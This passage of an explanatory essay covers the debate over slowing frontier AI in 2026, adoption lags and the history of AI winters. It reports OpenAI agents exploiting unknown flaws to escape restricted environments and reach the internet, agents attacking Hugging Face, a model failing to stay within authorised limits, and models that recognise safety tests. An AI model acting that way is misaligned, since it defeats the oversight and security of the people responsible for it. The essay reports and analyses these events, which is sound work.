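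Neither man names a date or a result that would let companies speed up again. Under Amodei's plan, development never stops, but a company takes "adequate time" to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that it has done so. How much the plan slows development depends on who decides what is adequate.

Rodriguez compares two ways of making this more definite. With safety checkpoints, a company may keep going until its model shows a dangerous ability, and must then prove that it can control the model before making it more powerful. If the tests work, the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, but a model that recognises tests undermines them. The dangerous model also already exists by the time a checkpoint applies, so someone could steal it. A speed limit, such as a slowly rising cap on training compute, applies earlier and doesn't require anyone to judge whether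 a model is safe. But engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so the cap restrains development less and less.

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new frontier model may help build the next one. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to its own new frontier models, with an exception for safety research.

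According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, between one and two months apart. At that rate, a two-week wait before a new model could start work would take up less than half of the gap between models. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a model would usually have a successor before it could start work, and the AI doing research would lag a generation or two behind the best AI.

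### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

By the time Amodei published his September essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had already interrupted some of their work. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

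OpenAI's broadest pause followed the September escape. It stopped training its most capable models on about 20 September and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and said it had found no easy way for agents to get out without its monitors noticing. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

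OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, with no noticeable slowdown.

Anthropic then announced the longest delay so far, of at least six weeks. It moved pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that the company would use it to improve security and alignment, and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January. Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

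These interruptions are small next to the acceleration that Amodei describes. A company moving at twice its old pace could stand completely still for six weeks and still make about 1.8 years of old-style progress in a year. Anthropic is not standing still, since researchers can go on working while a training run waits. Suspending releases does even less about recursive self-improvement, because a model can help to build its successor without ever reaching a customer. When METR reported on the company in November, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

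### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is the best evidence for Amodei's claim about acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the reason, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

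Sceptics can find plenty of support in METR's own work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually quickly on these. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that it does little research entirely on its own.

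The staff's own impressions of their productivity are less reliable than they seem. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A randomised trial it ran in 2025 supports that caution. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

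That trial used tools from early 2025, and METR has struggled to repeat it. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. The old result is therefore weak evidence about today's tools, but people may be no better at judging their own speed than they were then. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI tools in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

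For a while, Anthropic's own assessment was the strongest evidence on the sceptical side. The company has a safety threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August 2026 it said it had not seen a sustained doubling of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

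METR's figures for the rise in pace and for AI's share of it are both too uncertain to show whether AI alone had doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7, just short of a doubling. Mowshowitz notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

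On 10 November Anthropic changed its position and told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anthropic's August finding is therefore no longer much of an argument against acceleration.

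Even a confirmed doubling would not show that progress is running away, because that requires the pace to keep rising. Whether it does depends on how much harder each further increase becomes. Suppose a company moving at twice its old pace doubles its pace again each time it makes as much progress as used to take two years. The next doubling takes a year, the one after it six months, then three months, and the pace grows without limit within two years, much as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year. If each needs four times as much, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, and the acceleration fades.

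A single doubling is consistent with all three cases. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this. People who want a slower pace can make their argument without the runaway case. They worry about the gap between AI progress and safety work, which is growing if progress has only doubled and safety work has not.

### Who gains from a slower pace?

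Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market launch ever when it told investors that it had crossed the threshold. A company also advertises its product when it says the product is almost too powerful to release. Czerniawski also makes the more specific complaint that pacing rules would protect the leading companies.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few powerful laboratories in one country agreeing on how fast AI may advance while the government exempts them from competition law. Such laws exist because rivals who agree to hold back can harm everyone else. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, shares Czerniawski's worry about the cost of compliance. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

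The obvious reply is that slowing down costs the leaders money. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google can win Anthropic's customers while Anthropic waits. A limit on the most advanced models should also help smaller companies catch up, until they reach the frontier and the limit applies to them too.

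This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic's delay is only for show, but it is a weaker defense of the rules Amodei wants, because a company that would lose ground by slowing down alone protects its position if a rule slows all its closest rivals too. Gomez's objection is strongest against limits that the companies would negotiate among themselves. It is weaker against a waiting period set by Congress, though the companies would no doubt lobby over the details.

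People on both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei's call, is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that companies use to train AI. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. But Grace and Yudkowsky had no frontier model to sell when they argued for restraint, so the case for a slower pace can't be only a business strategy.

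Suspicion of motives would matter less if outsiders could check the evidence. Redactions to METR's report removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them, saying that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be sincere, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Embedded evaluators would see more than the public does, but Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution regards this oversight as voluntary and under the companies' control until they publish firm commitments.

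## The case that adoption, not invention, is the slow part

Amodei's proposals would slow frontier development, but a new model helps hardly anyone until people adopt it. A hospital gains nothing from AI that its doctors don't use. Harm can come much earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If the benefits depend mainly on adoption and the gravest dangers come mainly from the frontier, the pace of each should be judged separately. On this view, a country could slow frontier development and speed up adoption while giving up very little.

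### What took electric factories forty years

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known argument that adoption sets the pace. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but over decades and with people still in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell illustrates this with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Diffusion is usually the slowest stage because organisations have to change how they work, and in areas like medicine they have good reason to be careful. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that the health-records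 company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against real patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already spotted.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David's history of factory electrification. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to every machine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each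 machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, trained electricians and managers who understood the new layout, and few owners wanted to scrap a working plant. Productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

The comparison has limits. Motors improved and electricity got much cheaper over those forty years, so some of the lag was a wait for better technology. Software also spreads without new buildings, and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

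### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau has the most representative figures on AI use by American businesses. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million. Each business therefore answers once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. It now asks about AI use in any business function, so the older figures can't be compared with the new ones.

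With the new wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of U.S. Census Bureau data by the consultant Kent Applied. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the overall share at 19.8% in early May, so adoption rose by 2.5 points in the first half-year and by 4.8 points in the next five months. About three-quarters of businesses still don't use AI, but adoption is growing faster than before.

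Businesses have also predicted their own adoption well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June. Just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, close to the May figure.

These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

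Other surveys give much higher figures, largely because they ask different people about different things. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares several. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, where a single department's use would be enough to count. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) appears to use Ramp's data but describes the share as "more than half of all businesses", over twice the Census Bureau's figure. Workers can also use AI before their employers adopt it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*,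 reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

Organisations can adopt AI without gaining much from it. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% reported any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. In August, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Neither survey is representative. Profit is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because if competition forces companies to pass their savings on, customers gain but profits don't rise.

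### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for the lag because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

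Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The extra code piled up where people review changes and decide what to publish.

The economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. If a stage depends equally on both, doubling the AI's contribution would raise the stage's output by about 21%, and even an unlimited AI contribution would raise it by only 26%, unless people did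 more or AI took over their part.

The team also found that new apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where some of the largest gains could be. Even so, an independent study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), is consistent with these findings. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6%.

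### From a candidate drug to a patient

The moral case for speed rests mainly on medicine, where the gap between invention and benefit is longer than in software. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, analysed drug trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9% of drugs that entered trials were approved.

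| Step | Usual time | What better AI can shorten | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in the body and designing a molecule | 3 to 6 years, including the next step | Most of the searching and designing | Making the molecule and checking it in a laboratory |
| Tests in cells and animals | | Some tests, by predicting the result | Watching animals for months for slow poisoning |
| Phase 1: safety in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | Planning and paperwork | Watching how human bodies respond |
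| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | 3.6 years | Choosing patients likely to respond | Waiting for the disease to change |
| Phase 3: proof in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | Finding patients and analysing results | Waiting for relapses, strokes or deaths |
| Approval | 1.3 years | Writing and checking the application | Inspecting factories, weighing benefit against harm |
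| Delivery | Years to decades | Finding undiagnosed patients | Paying for the drug and staffing clinics |

If AI cut the first two steps from five years to one, a new drug would still take about eleven and a half years. AI could do more good by picking better drugs. Only 29% of drugs pass phase 2, and if AI doubled that, about 16% of the drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 8%. No single drug would get through faster, but patients would get a treatment years earlier if the first candidate for their disease worked than if the first three failed.

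Amodei went much further in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That period would begin only once there are AI systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies. He expected the objection that clinical trials are slow, and answered that this is largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Doubling a drug's effect does cut the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter. But researchers would still have to wait for side effects that take years to appear, or for a slow disease to run its course.

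Sceptics have a good argument from the history of drug development. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Over the same period, scientists became much faster at reading DNA and screening chemicals. Speeding up these early steps didn't help much when tests in cells and animals remained poor predictors of a drug's effects in people. Amodei would answer that earlier tools sped up single tasks, while the AI he has in mind would do all of a biologist's thinking. That may be right, but such an AI would still need data about human bodies, and much of that comes from trials.

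Drugs designed with AI have only begun to test this. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 had passed phase 1, an unusually high share, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2, according to a 2024 count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues. Ten trials are too few to tell a real improvement from luck. The best-known case is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal lung-scarring disease. The company says it went from choosing a target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients published in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, and the drug still needed a large trial nearly six years after work on it began.

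The AI company Recursion dropped its lead drug for a brain-vessel disorder in May 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm an early benefit. The AI drug furthest along is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that succeeded in two phase 3 trials in late 2025. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition, because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations.

Society can shorten the later steps without better AI. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, so a perfect designer would have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The process took eleven months instead of the usual decade because of public money, overlapping trials, factories that companies built before they had results, and a virus that spread quickly enough to show within months who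 was protected. Delivery can cause the longest delay. Pills that cure most hepatitis C have existed since 2013, but the World Health Organization estimates that by 2022 only about a fifth of infected people had received treatment, and that about 240,000 people died of the disease that year.

### Speeding up protection first

A society can try to develop technologies that protect people before those that endanger them. Bostrom named this differential technological development in 2002. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. A vaccine, for example, is worth much more if it exists before anyone can engineer a new virus than if it arrives a year later.

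Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a rival to e/acc in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to accelerate technologies such as vaccines, indoor air filters and software with mathematically proven security, preferably ones that don't concentrate power in a few hands. In January 2025 he added an emergency measure harsher than anything in Amodei's plan. If milder rules prove too weak, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, using chips that stop working without regular permission from international bodies.

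Differential development is hard to apply to general AI because the same skill often serves both attack and defence. A model that finds software flaws helps owners fix them and criminals exploit them. Slow adoption makes this worse because an attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, but a fix protects only those who have installed it. Hospitals and water companies can take months or years to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as a reason to expect gradual change, but it is also a reason to worry about frontier models.

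Speeding up defence mostly means helping ordinary organisations use existing technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, argues that wide adoption depends on training many engineers in the relevant skills: "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter." Faster adoption has its own dangers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the rise of AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health, surprised most observers. Those harms came from wide use of systems that were already public.

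### Could the frontier slow at little cost?

Some supporters of speed think pacing would serve their aims. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying, which means that hurrying causes mistakes that lose more time than it saves. Gene therapy is a possible precedent. In 1999 an eighteen-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators halted trials there, money left the field, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Some of that delay came from technical problems that caution would not have solved, so the precedent is suggestive at best. OpenAI's September halt to training is a small example of lost time in AI.

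Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, rejects Amodei's premise about catastrophic risk but argues that a slower pace would ease several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the leading laboratories. His account of 2025 is good evidence that AI can become more useful without a better model. He argues that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was so compelling in November because of a change to the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out work. Rodriguez likewise thinks that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy.

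Even when adoption is slow, a delay at the frontier can still delay the benefits. If hospitals take ten years to put any discovery into practice, a discovery made one year later reaches patients one year later. A delay is harmless only where there is a backlog. A hospital that has five useful AI tools waiting and can introduce one a year loses nothing when the sixth is a year late. Many businesses have such a backlog, since they use AI in only a few functions and could spend years extending it to the rest. In medicine, a delay in discovery would mostly mean an equal delay for patients, because a cure that depends on a future discovery still needs years of trials after the discovery is made.

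The main objection to a slower frontier is therefore that some benefits need systems better than today's. Amodei explicitly assumes such systems in his forecast for biology. Writers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, likewise argue in a Noahpinion post that a slowdown could delay cures and robotic labour, though they still think the option to slow down is worth preparing. Better systems can also speed up adoption itself, because unreliability is one reason people hold off using AI. The GitHub study supports this. Autocomplete raised software releases by only 10%, but all three generations of tools together, including the newer agents, raised them by 30%, even though humans still slowed the later stages.

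How much we would lose from a slowdown depends on how far AI could advance without one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of its own adoption, such as redesigning a factory, which no dynamo could do. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan concedes that his claim about limits in the outside world is too imprecise for a single forecasting question, though he thinks people can still test it. Ajeya Cotra suggests watching whether skills that AI learns in one kind of task carry over to others. If they do, AI will need less of the experience that is slow and costly to gain in each new workplace, and adoption could speed up sharply.

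Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become better at withstanding accidents and misuse. They don't conclude that governments should slow frontier AI development, and they worry that restricting who can build AI would concentrate power. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of pacing often have in mind a future that is very fast by historical standards but "not all that fast". People who expect that future have little to fear from frontier AI, but they also have less to lose from slowing it. Each year of delay would be a far greater loss to people who expect AI to do a century of biology in a decade, but they also have the most reason to fear what such a system could do.

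## Could AI have been developed sooner?

If a year without better AI does as much harm as AI's most hopeful supporters think, then any years the field wasted did serious harm too. Researchers were already training neural networks in the 1950s, and Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human job by 1985, yet ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. It's natural to suspect that something went wrong in between and delayed AI, but even if that were shown, it wouldn't follow that AI should have come sooner.

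People who think AI lost decades usually blame neglect. They say a hostile book in 1969 turned researchers away from neural networks, and a hostile report in 1973 turned funders away from AI in general. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed slow computers instead. Others point to things that did not yet exist, such as large labelled datasets, convenient software and reliable training methods.

Each explanation implies a different history. If neglect was to blame, the research should have gone well until the attacks and picked up again when money and interest returned. If computers were too slow, each kind of task should have become possible once machines were fast and cheap enough, whatever method was popular. If other parts were missing, fast computers should have been available for years before anyone could use them for AI.

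### Did a book stop neural-network research?

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built a machine called the perceptron with money from the US Navy. The historian Thomas Haigh describes it in *Between the Booms*, an article in Communications of the ACM. A camera with 400 pixels sent signals through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. During training, the machine changed these weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers.

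A network with only one layer of adjustable weights can't learn some simple rules. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *a* and *b*, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. We want it to fire only when exactly one input is 1. Then *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*, and *t* can't be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are 0. But this means *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. A middle layer of units solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody knew a dependable way to adjust the weights leading into it.

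Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and judged that networks with more layers would probably disappoint too. Minsky later recalled that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, and claimed that "our book put a stop to those". If he was right, the book may have delayed AI by more than a decade.

The dates don't fit his claim. Olazaran interviewed early researchers and the officials who funded them for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), and found that the field was in crisis by 1965 or 1966. Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train the inner layers. A 1961 review had already used the two-input rule above to illustrate what a single layer can't do. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford found ways to train two layers that worked in some experiments,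 but it didn't find a general method and moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for its networks in 1966 and took up robotics.

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was already failing to attract large sums well before the book came out in 1969. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions and preferred other kinds of AI. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding, doubted that more money would have achieved much with the hardware of the time.

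So the book can't have started the decline, though it probably prolonged it. Many people thought a proof about the limits of single-layer networks applied to all neural networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure, but by then few people were left to take up the argument, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the next year. Haigh's *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, refers to an analysis that found researchers in the 1970s and 1980s cited work on neural networks much less often than work on symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols using rules that people write.

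Olazaran argues that nothing in the book logically required the field to drop multilayer networks. That's true, but researchers had spent years trying and failing to train such networks, so it was reasonable to work on something else.

The method they lacked was backpropagation. It works backwards through a network's layers from the error in its output, using the chain rule from calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the core calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed applying it to neural networks in his 1974 thesis. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986. Those twelve years are the best evidence that neglect of the field delayed progress, because a larger and more fashionable field would probably have noticed Werbos's proposal sooner.

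Computers of the time could have made some use of the method. TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to play backgammon at a high level in 1992, took roughly 2 × 10^13 arithmetic operations to train. The fastest computer of 1970 could perform around 10^7 operations a second on real programs, so it could have trained TD-Gammon in about 23 days. Networks of this size also had practical uses. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques, and at one point these networks read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States.

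Backpropagation was well known after 1986, but neural networks still took 26 years to take over the field. Neglect therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neural networks might not have succeeded sooner even if work on them had started earlier.

### Lighthill and the AI winters

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He spent two months on the assessment. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) combines his survey with replies from other scientists, and in it they argue over whether AI was a coherent field. Lighthill accepted work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, but he was deeply disappointed by the work meant to connect them, which was chiefly on robots. According to the report's modern editors, British academics lost confidence in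 AI for almost a decade.

Lighthill blamed much of the failure on the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 30^10, or 6 × 10^14, possible sequences for the next ten moves. Searching one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work. By this argument, faster computers would hardly help, because doubling a computer's speed lets it search only a fifth of a move further.

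John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had been developing shortcuts to contain it. He also wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and reported it without explaining how the program worked, and that nobody had found a general way to represent knowledge of the world. He called AI "only moderately successful" and thought this was perhaps to be expected for such a difficult problem. His account weakens the claim that neglect slowed AI, because he led one of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world and still lacked the ideas he needed.

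The report did less damage outside Britain than its reputation suggests. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh doubts that it caused an international collapse. The main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first "AI winter". Membership measures interest rather than funding, and leading laboratories did suffer when Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use, but the field as a whole was growing quickly.

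Lighthill's criticism also was not aimed mainly at the kind of AI that later succeeded, since he saw some promise in computer models of neural networks. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the Edinburgh researchers, supervised Hinton's doctorate, which began in the year Lighthill wrote his survey. Bushell (2025) writes about Longuet-Higgins in *Brain boxes*. After finishing the degree, Hinton moved through four institutions in ten years, partly because so few places wanted anyone to work on neural networks.

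The winter that followed the 1980s was much harsher. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and most of these investments disappointed. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

The boom before this winter brought a lot of funding but no large advances, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle. The US military's Strategic Computing programme alone spent about $1 billion in the decade from 1983, but very little of the boom's money went to neural networks. The winter may even have helped neural networks. Haigh finds that AI became more varied once people lost faith in the dominant approach. More funding in the 1970s could easily have gone to more robots and expert systems rather than to neural networks.

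### Moravec's argument from computing power

Moravec made the best-known case that computers were too slow in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but he calculated that a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second in both years. As prices fell, laboratories had bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec considered that speed enough to match an insect's nervous system, so he was not surprised that AI programs had failed to match a person's.

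He estimated the human brain's computing power from the retina. Robot-vision programs could imitate the retina's work at about a billion instructions a second, and the whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, which gave him 10^14 instructions a second. He expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s. This has held up well as a guess at when computers would start to seem broadly intelligent. But the estimate covers only the power needed to run a mind, and training today's models takes vastly more computing than running them.

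The history of computer chess supports Moravec. McCarthy thought that master-level play would probably have to wait until programs could recognise the general patterns, or "chess ideas", that human players use. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second. Lighthill was right that the number of positions explodes as a program looks further ahead, but good shortcuts can cut the growth for each further move from a factor of 30 to between five and six, and hardware eventually became fast enough to handle what remained.

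Speech recognition followed a similar course. In the 1970s IBM researchers stopped trying to write down the rules of English and instead had computers estimate which word was likely to follow another. They trained the system partly on 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could keep up with a speaker, a speed that enthusiasm alone could not have achieved in 1984.

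Moravec's explanation fits the failures of the 1970s less well than he thought, because the backgammon example shows that the best machines of the time could have handled at least some neural networks. By his own account, the shortage of computing power was also partly the field's choice, so some of the delay it caused was avoidable. A few laboratories could have pooled their money and run much larger experiments, as IBM did for chess and speech.

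### Minsky's opposite complaint

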